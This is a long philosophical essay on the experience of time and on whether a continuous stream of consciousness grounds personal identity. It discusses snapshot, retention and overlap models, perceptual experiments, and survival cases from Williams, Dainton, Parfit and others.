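
Philippe Chuard, who defends the cinematic model, accepts that the light seems to change before the viewer's eyes. He explains this by the order of the snapshots that make up her experience, the gradual transitions between them, her memories of earlier ones and her inability to notice small gaps.

Chuard needs a series of still experiences to seem like an experience of change. Films are weak evidence for this, because their still pictures cause an experience of motion without anyone in the audience experiencing them as still. Robin Le Poidevin has suggested, in Chuard's defence, that the visual system might add an impression of pure motion to a single snapshot. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank, for example, part of the bank seems to drift upwards without getting any higher. Critics answer that even this drifting seems to go on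 for a while. A traffic light also changes colour without moving, so the theory would need another mechanism for colour, and more for sounds, tastes and bodily feelings.

On this model, neighbouring snapshots are linked because they usually resemble each other and earlier ones affect later ones, for instance by leaving memories. Resemblance cannot make her one person. If a stranger is waiting beside her at the crossing, her experience of the green light resembles his much more closely than it resembles her own experience of the red light a moment earlier. The snapshot theorist is left with causation, and can say that she persists because her states belong to one causal series, as the Buddhists said of Devadatta. But then the felt passage from one moment to the next is only how such a series seems.

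### Retentions: represented content

Retentional theorists today usually explain Husserl's retention as a kind of representation. A headline takes a second to read and can report a war that lasted six years, because what represents something need not share its properties. In the same way, a very brief state can represent a light as turning from red to green. Geoffrey Lee argues that information about what has just happened can affect what someone thinks or does next only if the brain holds a trace of it together with information about what is happening now. That seems plausible for many kinds of processing, but it doesn't show that the brain produces the experience of time in the same way.

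If we add memories to the cinematic model, each moment contains a view of the present and an awareness of the past. The retentional model says the same, so "retention" may be just a new word for memory. Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, thinks the two sides really disagree about what perception is. For Reid, perceiving something means being in direct contact with it, which is impossible with a red light that is no longer showing. Retentional theorists think of perception as a state that represents the world correctly or incorrectly, and such a state can represent what is already over.

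But a state that can represent the past correctly can also misrepresent it, as when the replica on Mars seemed to hear re before mi. A replica's retention can also be accurate. If the machine scans the listener just as the light turns green, and builds her replica in front of another light that has also just turned green, the replica seems to see a change that really happened. So neither the content of a retention nor its accuracy guarantees that the same subject, or any subject, had an earlier experience. A defender of the constitutive reading has to add that an earlier experience caused the retention "in the right way", a condition that also caused problems for quasi-memory.

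### Extended experiences: shared parts

The extensional model, in the form Russell and Foster gave it, holds that neighbouring experiences share parts. For example, a viewer sees red give way to green and sees the green light stay green. Her first glimpse of green is part of both experiences.

Overlap is a much stronger link than retention, because two experiences can share a part only if both exist. The replica at the crossing never sees its light change, because seeing the change would include seeing red, and its first experience begins with green. It will be wrongly convinced that it saw the change. Kant's example of the elastic balls showed that the defender of the constitutive reading needs a difference between continuing someone's hearing and starting afresh with a complete set of apparent memories. That difference can be stated in terms of shared parts, without mentioning a substance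 or a person, though shared parts don't enable anyone to tell from the inside which has happened.

Barry Dainton, who has developed this model in detail, treats co-consciousness as a basic relation that we know from experience but cannot define. Simon Prosser replies that he has no idea what it would be like for two of his experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless he simply still had the earlier one in short-term memory. Zahavi adds that if Dainton can call his relation basic, Husserl can say the same of retention. That seems fair, so extensional theorists cannot win the argument merely by objecting that retention is mysterious. Their model's advantage is that shared parts cannot misrepresent anything.

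Because co-consciousness is symmetric, it doesn't explain why a person sees red turn into green and not the reverse. Dainton answers that every content of experience has a direction of flow built into it.

Ian Phillips goes further and holds that stretches of experience are more basic than the moments in them. If he is right, the moments in half a second of seeing depend on the whole stretch, so their being joined cannot be what makes it one experience. A defender of the constitutive reading can accept this, because her chain can join overlapping stretches instead of moments.

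### Later events that change what people report

All three models assume that we can say roughly what someone experiences and when. Several experiments make this difficult.

In 1976 Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published work on how people see two differently coloured spots flashed in different places. *The Logic of Appearance* describes a version in which a red spot appeared, then a green one a short distance away, each for about 150 milliseconds with a gap of about 50 milliseconds. People reported one spot that moved across and abruptly turned green about halfway. The green spot had not yet flashed when the moving spot would have been halfway, so the later flash must have affected what they reported seeing before it. They also counted one spot where there were two, much as the listener heard one note through the hidden handover.

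Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick had found a similar effect on the skin in 1972. They delivered five very brief pulses at the wrist, five partway up the arm and five at the elbow. People felt a series of evenly spaced taps hopping up the arm. The second pulse was at the wrist, but people reported feeling it further up the arm, where no pulse had yet been delivered. A lone beep can have a comparable effect on vision. If it comes between two flashes that are each paired with a beep, people may see an extra flash located between the real ones. *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, in which the visual cortex sustains the illusory flash long enough for the last real flash to shift its position.

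Rick Grush, a retentional theorist, thinks that the brain keeps estimating the whole course of recent events and revises its estimate as new information arrives. On his account, the person first feels the second tap at the wrist. A moment later she has a new experience of that tap as having been further up the arm, and she remembers the new experience. Dainton thinks that the brain settles on one version before it produces any experience. Grush objects that all perception would then always have to be late. Phillips thinks that what happens within a few hundred milliseconds can help determine what someone experienced at any point during that period.

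People's reports of what they felt come only afterwards, so they fit both Grush's explanation and Dainton's. But if Grush is right, retentions misrepresent earlier experiences in ordinary people and not just in replicas. On his account, a person feels the second tap at her wrist, and her later experience then presents it as having been further up her arm.

These illusions may show less about consciousness than philosophers have hoped. Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, built a simulated network of randomly connected, slow-reacting units and found that its responses could show the colour change in mid-path, although they had not trained it to do this. They suggest that the effect is a by-product of how the brain processes signals. However, they did not compare their network's responses with people's. They also accept that some activity in the brain must correspond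 to what people see, which leaves open the question of when people see it.

### Does perception come in frames?

Some of the best evidence that perception comes in separate chunks is from experiments with a display of vertical lines. A central line appears for 20 milliseconds, followed by pairs of lines further and further out, so that people see two streams moving apart. If the lower half of the central line is shifted slightly to one side, every line in the stream they are watching looks shifted, though the others are straight. If a later line has the opposite shift, the two shifts cancel out.

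Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, told people about the second shift and asked them to report only the first. Nobody could do it when the shifts were 290 milliseconds apart, and about half could at 450 milliseconds. They then used three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The second merged with the first but not with the third, although it was twice as close in time to the third, so closeness in time does not decide what merges. They concluded that the brain collects information unconsciously during a window of up to 450 milliseconds and that people perceive the result only when the window closes. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that showing another object, such as a ring, during the stream did not end the window early.

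Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded the brain activity of 18 people watching these streams. People named the direction of a single shift correctly 70 per cent of the time, but with two opposite shifts they scored 47 per cent, about chance. Yet their brain activity differed between streams with two shifts and streams with none. An early pattern appeared at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after the first shift, and a later one appeared further forward at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. The researchers interpret the early pattern as unconscious processing and the later one as accompanying the conscious percept. The later pattern also accompanies people's reports, so it may partly reflect deciding what to answer.

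Even if these researchers are right about the windows, their results don't support the cinematic model. When a window closes, people see a stream of moving lines, not a still picture. A brief state that represents a longer stretch of movement fits the retentional model better. Hoerl points out that an extensional theorist can also accept chunks, if each extended experience is a sequence of phases with brief periods of unawareness between them, and that snapshots could follow one another without gaps.

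A second body of evidence concerns brain rhythms. Johannknecht, Schnitzler and Lange (2025), in *Subliminal visual stimulation produces behavioural oscillations in multiple frequencies*, distinguish rhythmic perception from discrete perception. Perception is rhythmic if it works better at some phases of a cycle than at others. It is discrete if events merge when they fall within the same time window and stay separate when they fall in different windows. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* (2026) argues from rhythmic perception to discrete perception. It cites an experiment in which people's success at detecting faint stimuli depended on the phase of a 7-hertz rhythm about 200 milliseconds beforehand. But sensitivity can rise and fall seven times a second while perception remains continuous.

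In *Phase-dependent EEG decoding of continuous visual stimuli*, Deodato and Melcher (2026) showed 22 people striped patches for two seconds at a time and trained a computer program to tell coarse stripes from fine ones using recordings of their brain activity. In the last second of each display, the program's accuracy rose and fell smoothly with the alpha rhythm, which runs at 8 to 13 cycles a second. The effect averaged only 1.5 per cent, and there was none for the direction of the stripes. Deodato and Melcher say that such a rhythm does not imply that perception is a series of snapshots.

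If each alpha cycle were a frame, people with faster alpha rhythms should have shorter frames, and this should affect how far they misjudge the position of moving objects. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) reports no correlation between alpha frequency and the size of these illusions. The sizes of the different illusions did not correlate with one another either, although they should if one sampling process caused them all. The study could have missed a very small effect, and it does not rule out a role for other rhythms.

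Supporters of frames also disagree about how long a frame lasts. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, describes proposed "functional moments" of 30 to 60 milliseconds and a subjective present of 2 to 3 seconds. An alpha cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, and the windows for shifted lines last up to 450 milliseconds. The brain could use all of these durations for different purposes, but they cannot all be the length of a frame of consciousness. In a review, Peter White (2018) concluded that nobody had decisively refuted the frame hypothesis, but that the evidence did not consistently support any particular length. The newer studies make it likely that people merge some features within separate windows, but they give much weaker support to the claim that consciousness itself comes in frames.

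### What introspection leaves open

Andrew Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that introspection cannot settle whether experience is continuous, though many people will feel that no experiment is needed. When a violinist slides smoothly up from one pitch to another, for example, the listener's experience seems continuous.

He calls an experience smooth if its character changes perfectly gradually, as in hearing a slide, and gappy if it changes abruptly, as in hearing three separate notes. (Seeing a light jump from red to green is gappy in this sense.) Lee sets out the case for continuity as follows, leaving aside mixed cases:

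1. Some experiences are smooth.
2. Smooth experiences are not gappy.
3. Every experience is either continuous or discrete.
4. If an experience is discrete, it is gappy.
5. So some experiences are continuous.

The argument is valid, but Lee rejects the fourth premise. To explain why, he defines continuity mathematically, as a relation between two features of the experience. The slide is continuous in pitch with respect to time if it covers an infinitely divisible stretch of experienced time and small enough changes in time bring changes in pitch as small as you like. The second condition means that for any experienced time t and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the pitch at any experienced time less than δ from t differs from the pitch at t by less than ε.

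Suppose that experienced time and pitch both come in smallest steps, as whole numbers do. Two values are adjacent if no value lies between them. Lee calls an experience contiguous if it covers an unbroken series of adjacent times, and the pitches at adjacent times are always the same or adjacent. If the pitches at successive times are 4, 5, 6, 6, 5, the experience is contiguous, but if they are 4, 6, 9, it is not. On his analysis, an experience is gappy when it lacks intermediate values at intermediate places. A contiguous slide lacks none, because there are no pitches between adjacent ones. So the slide is both discrete and smooth, and the fourth premise is false.

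Lee argues that a discrete experience need not feel discrete, because an experience can have a feature without striking us as having it. If your present visual experience contains exactly 743 shades of colour, it contains a prime number of shades, but it doesn't strike you that way. He also thinks that we imagine discrete experience badly, because we picture something like a coarse digital image. We notice the jumps in such an image only because we are able to see the colours it leaves out.

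Lee even thinks that introspection may favour the discrete theory. If the slide were continuous, he argues, it would contain infinitely many pitches, and a finite mind could pick out only a finite number, or 0 per cent of the total. This argument is less convincing than the rest of his case, because the listener may be able to attend to the whole slide without picking out each pitch.

His result removes one argument for the constitutive reading, because we can no longer infer that an experience is continuous from its smoothness. But it does the reading little harm, because a chain of co-conscious experiences needs only finitely many links. The experiences could be discrete as long as each is co-conscious with the next. Smoothness doesn't guarantee co-consciousness either. The last pitch the listener hears could be adjacent to the first pitch her neighbour hears, and the two listeners would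 still be different people.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system such as part of the brain. In 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch wrote that each experience spans about a hundred milliseconds, and that the apparent stream is really "a discrete succession of 'snapshots'". This was awkward for a theory meant to start from what experience is like. In 2022 Ishan Singhal and two colleagues objected that the theory left out the unity of experience over time, and they proposed adding an axiom that experience is always extended, continuous and directed.

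Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) write in *Why does time feel the way it does?* that "time is a structure, not a process". They divide the experienced present into moments of various lengths, each of which seems to point away from now towards what has just been. Shorter moments lie within longer ones. Where two moments partly overlap, the overlap is itself a moment, and the two together make up a longer one. They then look for a physical system with the same structure. Their model is a row of seven units in which each unit influences its neighbour on one side (weight 0.6) much more strongly than its neighbour on the other (weight 0.1). They calculate that the row, in a single state, has causes and effects arranged in the same way as experienced moments.

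*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) keeps this account and still calls an experience the shortest "snapshot or moment", though it allows that an experience can contain a feeling of succession. The theory has kept its snapshots since 2015, but each one can now present a change from red to green. This moves the theory from the cinematic model towards the retentional one.

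The overlapping moments all belong to a single experience. They explain why the light seems to change within that experience, but they don't join it to the next one. So they don't form the chain that a defender of the constitutive reading wants, one that would make the person who sees green the person who saw red. If anything in the theory makes them the same person, it is presumably the brain that has both experiences.

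### Real and apparent continuity

The constructive reading needs only apparent continuity. A mind could produce the idea of a lasting light, or a lasting self, from a series of snapshots that seemed continuous. Something like this happens with the coloured spots, where people see one moving spot although the display contains two separate ones.

The evidential reading also needs only apparent continuity, provided that the appearance is reliable. If the listener perceives the world in windows of 450 milliseconds, she may miss a change within one. This matters little for her judgement about a traffic light, since things rarely replace one another that fast without anyone noticing. Perceiving in windows also doesn't affect her evidence that she herself has lasted, as long as replicas are rare.

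The constitutive reading cannot be made equally undemanding, because it needs a real connection between one experience and the next. If it were enough that the listener's experience seemed to her to have continued, the replica at the crossing and the woman who walked there from the concert would both be the listener, although there are two of them. Only shared parts provide a real connection within experience itself. A retentional theorist has to supplement the content of the experience with a causal history, and a snapshot theorist has to rely on the causal history alone.

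This connection need not be mathematically continuous, but it does need overlap. If experiences came in separate windows that shared nothing, the chain of shared parts would break several times a second, even without unconscious gaps between the windows. A defender would then need something other than shared experience to make the listener the same person from one window to the next, and that might also make her the same person after a night's sleep.

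## The stream of consciousness as a criterion of survival, 1970 to 2021

Even if experiences overlap and form an unbroken chain through the listener's evening, a defender of the constitutive reading still has to show that the listener goes wherever the chain goes. Ordinary life does not test this, because the chain stays with the same brain, the same body and mostly the same memories. Philosophers have therefore invented cases in which the chain, brain, body and memories do not all stay together. The most influential pair of these cases seems to support opposite conclusions.

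### One operation described twice

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, imagined a machine that takes the information out of the brains of two people, A and B, and puts each person's into the other's brain. Afterwards, the person with A's body has B's character and seems to remember B's life, and vice versa. Williams calls them the A-body-person and the B-body-person to avoid prejudging who is who. Before the operation, the experimenter tells A and B that he will give one of these two people $100,000 afterwards and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, who should get which.

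Suppose that A wants the money to go to the B-body-person, B wants it to go to the A-body-person, and the experimenter does what B wants. The B-body-person, in agony, remembers choosing the opposite outcome and complains that he chose it to avoid this pain. The A-body-person takes the money and congratulates himself on his choice. A and B seem to have changed bodies, and each seems to have been right to care where his memories would go.

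Williams then tells another story, in which a captor threatens to torture a man the next day. The captor adds, one at a time, that by then the man will have forgotten the threat, that he will have forgotten his whole life, that he will have false memories instead, and that these will fit someone else's life because they will come from that person's brain. People can go mad and still feel pain, so the man seems right to stay afraid throughout. (Parfit's prisoner with Napoleon's memories is in much the same position.) But the captor has described what happened to A in the first story, leaving out only what happened to B.

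To find the point at which A should stop being afraid, Williams listed six operations, each of which ends with the torture of the person who has A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
3. A's character changes and he acquires invented memories.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They fit because the machine has copied them from B, who stays as he was.
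6. The machine also gives A's character and memories to B.

A has good reason to be afraid in the first case, and nothing in the next four seems to remove that reason, since the origin of his new memories doesn't affect how much the torture will hurt. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to B. If A survives the sixth operation as the B-body-person, then he isn't the A-body-person. But the A-body-person is exactly the same in the fifth case, so A isn't that person there either. Since there is nobody else for him to be in the fifth case, he must have stopped existing by then.

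One can reply that some of these cases are borderline. Williams thought this reply might satisfy an observer but would be useless to A, who cannot expect a pain that is neither quite his nor quite someone else's. He also thought we could not settle the matter by convention, as lawyers do with disputed property, because that would give A no reason to be less afraid. Williams ended by tentatively suggesting that A should pass the pain to the B-body-person.

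He also noticed that the story told from outside, about A and B, favours psychological continuity, while the story told to the victim favours bodily continuity, the reverse of what one might expect. Ninan (2021) observes in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that much of the later discussion has been about what to make of this.

### Moving the stream

Williams does not mention what happens to A's stream of consciousness in either story. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne (2005) think this omission creates the puzzle. They imagine two devices. A brain-state transfer device moves memories, beliefs and character from one brain to another. A stream diverter moves the flow of experience from one brain to another without a break, but leaves the memories, beliefs and character behind.

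If someone uses both devices on you and a man called Smith, your experience continues in Smith's brain, along with your memories, and you should dread what happens to Smith's body. If they use only the transfer device, your experience continues in your own brain, though you now seem to remember Smith's life, and you should dread what happens to your own body. On this diagnosis, both of Williams's stories lead to a correct verdict, but about different operations, because readers of the first assume that A's experience moves with his memories and readers of the second assume that it stays.

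This removes the conflict, but it doesn't treat the stories equally. Williams's machine moves only information, so, as he describes it, A's stream cannot leave A's brain. The second verdict is then right, and A should be afraid in all six cases, provided he stays awake. The first story persuades us only because we add something to it. Williams himself said that we could take the idea of changing bodies at face value if ghostly persons moved from one body to another, but that we cannot seriously believe in such persons. The stream diverter also moves something between bodies. If it makes sense, that is because experiences can share parts. The last experience in one brain would have to share a part with the first in the other, so the two brains would presumably have to work together for a moment.

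Dainton and Bayne build their criterion from the chain of co-conscious experiences. They call two experiences phenomenally continuous if such a chain links them, as it does over a waking day of about sixteen hours. They then claim that "all the experiences in a single (non-branching) stream of consciousness are co-personal", meaning that they belong to one person. For someone who stays awake, the criterion is this:

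- Person x at time t is person y at a later time t* if and only if an experience that x has at t is phenomenally continuous with one that y has at t*, and the stream does not branch.

People also survive dreamless sleep, so most defenders require only a continuing capacity for consciousness when there is no actual experience. Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, covers both cases by formulating the general approach as the view that personal persistence consists in phenomenal continuity, or in the continuity of something essential to it, such as the capacity. "Consists in" makes this a constitutive claim, not just the claim that the stream and the person always go together.

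### Losing everything else, and losing only consciousness

Two kinds of case support the criterion. In the first, the stream flows on while other things change. Suppose that a neuroscientist erases all the listener's memories between the third and eighth seconds of the note, and changes her character as well, but never interrupts her hearing. Dainton (2008), in *The Phenomenal Self*, argues that we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic psychological changes as long as our streams of consciousness flow on. He makes a similar case about the body by imagining that tiny non-biological devices replace your cells one at a time, and do the same work, while you remain conscious. You would no longer be an animal, he says, but you would still be there. Duncan imagines that aliens destroy all of you except your cerebrum while you are thinking that two and two make four. (Duncan also argues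 from what a single thought reveals about its thinker, without relying on imagined cases.)

Severe dementia, a less fanciful example, can destroy most of a person's memories, plans and character. Yet people who fear it expect to still exist when it happens, and they care how others will treat them then.

In the second kind of case, consciousness ends and everything else continues. Dainton and Bayne ask you to imagine permanently losing your capacity for consciousness while your body goes on talking, working and telling jokes, so that nobody can see any difference. They suspect that many people would view this loss in much the same way as imminent death. If that reaction is right, survival requires some form of continuing consciousness, or at least the capacity for it.

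Psychological theorists can accept much of this. Uzgalis (2008), in a review of *The Phenomenal Self*, points out that their idea of psychological continuity usually includes remembering what past experiences were like. The unconscious double has only "zombie memory", so it does not clearly have the continuity they require. Uzgalis accuses Dainton of weakening his rivals' view by claiming experiential memory for his own. He also doubts that experience and function can be separated. If they can't, Dainton and Bayne's devices could not move one without the other. This reply works well for the unconscious double, but less well for the listener who loses all her memories while the note sounds. Psychological theorists have to say that she no longer exists, although somebody is still hearing the note.

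Animalists, who hold that we are fundamentally human animals, can say that the unconscious double is you. They can grant that losing consciousness for good would be as bad as dying, and might give you no reason to care what happens next, but deny that it would be dying. Eric Olson, a leading animalist, accepts that the relations we care about need not coincide with numerical identity. Peter van Inwagen thinks that a detached cerebrum may be an organism, so he could say that the thinker in Duncan's example survives as a very badly injured animal. The replacement of every cell is a harder case for animalists. They have to say either that the person stops existing in the middle of an experience, or that our concern follows the stream to someone else.

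A theory that gives two sufficient conditions for survival, such as having the same stream of consciousness or having the same body, leads to a contradiction whenever different people meet them. Duncan shows this with a theory on which having the same brain or the same right arm is enough. If surgeons attach Peter's right arm to Quinton, the theory implies that Peter is identical both to the man with Peter's brain and to Quinton. By transitivity, those two men are identical to each other, which is false.

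### A distraction in the examples

Peter Unger, in *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990), warned that the presence of consciousness in these stories distorts our judgement. Suppose surgeons remove the part of the listener's brain that produces consciousness, use it to replace the same part of her neighbour's brain, and destroy the rest of the listener. The resulting person looks like the neighbour and remembers the neighbour's life. Many people would say that the listener had survived if her experience continued throughout, but far fewer would say so if the surgeons gave her an anaesthetic first. Yet an ordinary anaesthetic should not affect whether she survives.

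At least one of these reactions must be wrong. Defenders of the stream can trust the first and say that our reaction to the anaesthetic case is mistaken. Unger thought we should trust our reactions to the cases without consciousness. We have some reason to agree with him, because we usually picture a stream continuing by imagining having it. I can imagine from the inside being Napoleon on the morning of Waterloo, but that doesn't make me Napoleon. So someone who imagines hearing the rest of the note may seem to find herself there at the end only because she is the one imagining it. This weakens the evidence that a continuous stream is sufficient for survival, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. It also doesn't affect the example of the permanently unconscious double, in which there is nothing to imagine from the inside.

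### Whose stream is it?

In a passage that Duncan quotes, van Inwagen raises the charge of circularity: we must find out whether a situation contains one lasting thinker before we can tell whether it contains one continuous consciousness. His version of the charge is about how we find things out, but there is a parallel one about explanation. If the hearing of *do* and the hearing of *re* belong to one stream because one person has both, we cannot then say that she is one person because they belong to one stream.

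Dainton's answer relies on his view that co-consciousness is primitive. If we can understand co-consciousness without mentioning a person, we can use it to settle which experiences have a common owner. He adds that co-conscious experiences always share an owner, though one person's experiences need not all be co-conscious. For example, the listener's toothache yesterday was hers, but she does not experience it together with the violin.

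A relation can be left undefined and still depend on something else. Children learn to recognise brothers and sisters before they know anything about birth, and might treat "sibling" as a basic word, yet people are siblings because they share a parent. Co-consciousness might likewise depend on a shared owner. The owner could not be the whole explanation, because the toothache and the violin in Dainton's example have the same owner but are not co-conscious. A critic can still say that two experiences are co-conscious because they have the same owner and occur close enough together. The account would then be circular, even if the owner were only part of the explanation.

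Dainton needs another explanation of why a listener's experience of *do* joins her own experience of *re* and not her neighbour's, or a reason to think that nothing explains it. The obvious explanation, which mentions no person, is that a single process in one brain produces both experiences. Duncan takes this approach and suggests that two people at neighbouring times are phenomenally continuous only if the parts they share could still produce consciousness without the parts in which they differ. This avoids the circle, but identity now depends largely on a surviving piece of brain, when it was supposed to depend on experience. Dainton can say instead that the brain merely causes the experiences to be co-conscious, and that the listener's identity holds in virtue of their co-consciousness, whatever causes it. His example of the replaced cells supports him, if we trust it.

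The critic can still object to each link. Hearing *do* followed by *re* takes perhaps half a second, and it may be that only a subject who lasts that long can do it. Calling co-consciousness primitive does not rule this out. If it is true, we explain how the subject lasts through a concert by assuming that she lasts through each link. That would still explain long survival in terms of very short survival, but experience would not ground all identity over time.

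### When a stream divides

Parfit imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into the body of a different brother. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson calls the person before such an operation Wholly and the two people after it Lefty and Righty. Suppose the listener is Wholly, and she is still hearing the note when her brain is divided. Her hearing continues in both halves, but neither Lefty nor Righty is aware of what the other hears.

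Duncan suspects that the unity of consciousness makes this impossible, but defers the argument. It would need to show that her hearing could not continue on both sides. Showing that one subject cannot have two separate streams at once would not be enough, because Lefty and Righty may be two subjects.

Let w be the listener's last experience before the division, and l and r the first experiences of Lefty and Righty. Then w is co-conscious with l and with r, but l and r are not co-conscious with each other. The consequences depend on the direction in which a chain of co-conscious experiences may run.

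If chains may run back and then forward, a chain leads from l back to w and then forward to r. All three experiences then belong to one stream, so Lefty and Righty are one subject. They remain one subject years later, even if they live in different countries and have never met.

Suppose chains may run only forward in time, and let F(x, y) mean that a chain leads from x to y. Then F(w, l) and F(w, r) are true, but F(l, r) and F(r, l) are false. F is transitive but not symmetric, because no forward chain leads from l back to w. We can restore symmetry by counting x and y as linked if F holds in either direction. But then l is linked to w, and w to r, while l is not linked to r, so the new relation isn't transitive. Numerical identity is an equivalence relation, meaning it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and neither relation has all three properties. *Asymmetric Personal Identity* defends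 the view that being the same person can be asymmetric, but an asymmetric relation would not be numerical identity.

Gustafsson finds a related dilemma for theories based on psychological continuity. Suppose that a sleeping pill will make someone forget the last half-hour before she falls asleep. During that half-hour, no forward chain of memories leads from her to the woman who will wake up tomorrow. If only forward chains count, she should regard the pill as she would a fatal poison. But if chains may also run backward, Lefty has reason to care about Righty's future in the special way we care about our own. Gustafsson concludes that psychological continuity is not what matters unless the continuity of a brain underlies it. The stream theorist is better off, at least until the woman falls asleep. Her experience flows forward during the forgotten half-hour as at any other time, so the theorist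 can insist on forward chains without treating forgetting as death.

The word "non-branching" in Dainton and Bayne's criterion excludes these cases, as Parfit's similar condition does for psychological continuity. Under either condition, whether the listener survives as Lefty depends on what happens to Righty. Williams found a similar dependence absurd when he moved from his fifth case to his sixth. The dependence is especially awkward for Dainton and Bayne's criterion, because much of its support came from the thought that a stream cannot continue without its subject.

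David Lewis's solution relies on temporal parts, or stages. He took a person to be a largest possible collection of stages that are all linked to one another. Wholly's stages therefore belong to two people, who share them until the division, and nobody's survival depends on anyone else's. But the view also implies that two listeners sat in one seat and heard one note before the operation, and that how many there were depended on what surgeons did later.

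### One person in two places

If chains may run both ways, the listener is identical with both Lefty and Righty, so Lefty and Righty are identical. Dainton accepts this in his book, and compares it with time travel to make it easier to believe. If a woman of sixty travels back and sits next to herself at twenty, one person is in two seats at the same time. She has both grey hair and brown hair, but this is no contradiction, because she has them at different points in her own life. Lewis called the order of events in a traveller's life "personal time", and Dainton thinks it can branch. The listener is in a red room at a time on one branch and in a blue room at a time on the other. He suggests that we find this absurd only because it is unfamiliar.

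The comparison helps less than it seems to, because the younger woman will become the older one. A forward chain leads from one to the other, and each has a recognisable reason to care about the other. No forward chain joins Lefty and Righty, and neither will remember or undergo what the other is feeling now. They are usually said to be distinct because they have contradictory properties at the same time. Demarest, in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)*, argues that a shift to personal time does not save this explanation. On this view, they are distinct simply because one person branched into two, though why branching should have this effect remains a deep puzzle.

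Erdenk (2015), in *The Phenomenal Continuity Criterion of Personal Identity is Unwarranted*, argues that Dainton's position leads to a contradiction that personal time cannot remove. In Dainton's theory, a self is a system that can produce experience, and a chain of such systems counts as one lasting self. Lefty and Righty are each linked to Wholly, so each is identical with her. They are also linked to each other through her, so Erdenk infers that together they make up a single system, which is identical with her too. Righty would then be identical with the whole made up of Lefty and Righty, but a part cannot be identical with a whole that contains something else as well.

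The last step assumes that Lefty and Righty are distinct. If they are one self, as Dainton says, then adding one to the other does not make a larger whole. Erdenk's argument does show how much depends on that identity. To keep it, Dainton has to say that when Lefty screams in the red room, Righty is in agony at another place on a branching timeline, even though Righty feels well in the blue room.

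### Caring about someone who will not be you

A theorist can avoid these difficulties by giving up the claim that phenomenal continuity makes you the same person over time. It may still give you reason to look ahead with fear or hope, as Weber argues in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*. Suppose you learn that you will divide tonight, and that Lefty will wake up in a red room and get a flu shot, while Righty will wake up in a blue room and won't. You can imagine waking up in the red room and feeling the needle, and Weber thinks that in doing so you would anticipate Lefty's experience, even if Lefty will not be you. He also uses Unger's test of whether you would accept some pain now to spare Lefty much worse pain tomorrow if your preferences were purely selfish, and concludes that you would.

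David Velleman denied that anyone could anticipate the experiences of either successor, Lefty or Righty. He thought that the way our anticipation affects later experience must determine whose experience we anticipate, and your anticipation would affect Lefty and Righty equally. Weber answers that the details of what you imagine, together with what you believe, can pick out Lefty, since you expect only Lefty to wake up in a red room. You could not anticipate both experiences in one act, because you would have to imagine a consciousness that was not unified.

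On Weber's account, to anticipate an experience is to take it to lie downstream from your present ones. You can be wrong about this, since a man who firmly believes he is Joe Biden can anticipate Biden's flu shot. Anticipation therefore doesn't prove a real connection, but Weber holds that real phenomenal continuity is what justifies concern for someone's future. His account also explains why anticipation is usually a good guide to whom we should be concerned about. Concern can be directed at two people and need not be returned, so it doesn't have to be an equivalence relation, and forward chains suit it well.

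The drawback is that the theorist no longer has a criterion of identity. Experience would ground the reasons people normally think identity gives them, but something else, or nothing, would make the listener the same person as anyone in the future.

### The same subject, another person

Weber separates concern from identity by arguing that we can have reason to care about someone who is not us. Gottlieb (2021) argues in *Persistence Without Personhood* that identity can also hold without this reason for concern. He assumes that we are fundamentally subjects of experience and that phenomenal continuity makes us persist. But he uses "person" in Locke's forensic sense, for a being that we can hold responsible and that has reason to care about its own future. He argues that the same subject need not be the same person in this sense, or a person at all.

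In Gottlieb's first example, John dies and a being wakes up in an afterlife with experiences that continue John's stream. By assumption, this being is John, but he has no memories, beliefs or desires and cannot form any. He can taste lobster, but he cannot notice that he is tasting it, want more or remember it a second later. Gottlieb compares this with Ned Block's example, in which you are absorbed in conversation and suddenly notice that a drill has been running outside for a quarter of an hour. You heard the drill all along but made no use of what you heard. John's whole afterlife is like the time before you noticed the drill. Gottlieb concludes that John, before he dies, has no reason to care what his afterlife will contain.

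One can object that John should at least hope not to be in pain. Gottlieb replies that a sensation of pain need not hurt. On some theories, a pain hurts because the sufferer wants it to stop, and John can't want anything. On Colin Klein's theory, it hurts because of a further command directed at the sensation. That command is not an experience, so John can't have it either. Gottlieb's reply is consistent with Williams's claim that physical pain hardly depends on character or belief, because Williams was thinking of people who lose one set of beliefs and acquire another, while Gottlieb removes the ability to have any. But if a pain can hurt simply because of how it feels, John has something to fear, and phenomenal continuity alone gives him a reason to care. Gottlieb's first example therefore depends on theories of pain that rule this out.

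In the second example, John hates Bill and murders him. A device then replaces John's whole psychology without interrupting his stream of consciousness. The new John is kind and forgiving, remembers nothing of Bill, and cannot understand how anyone could commit such a murder. Gottlieb argues that the new John is the same subject as the murderer but a different person, whom we could not even consider blaming. Gottlieb says the same if John arranged the procedure himself, which is harder to accept.

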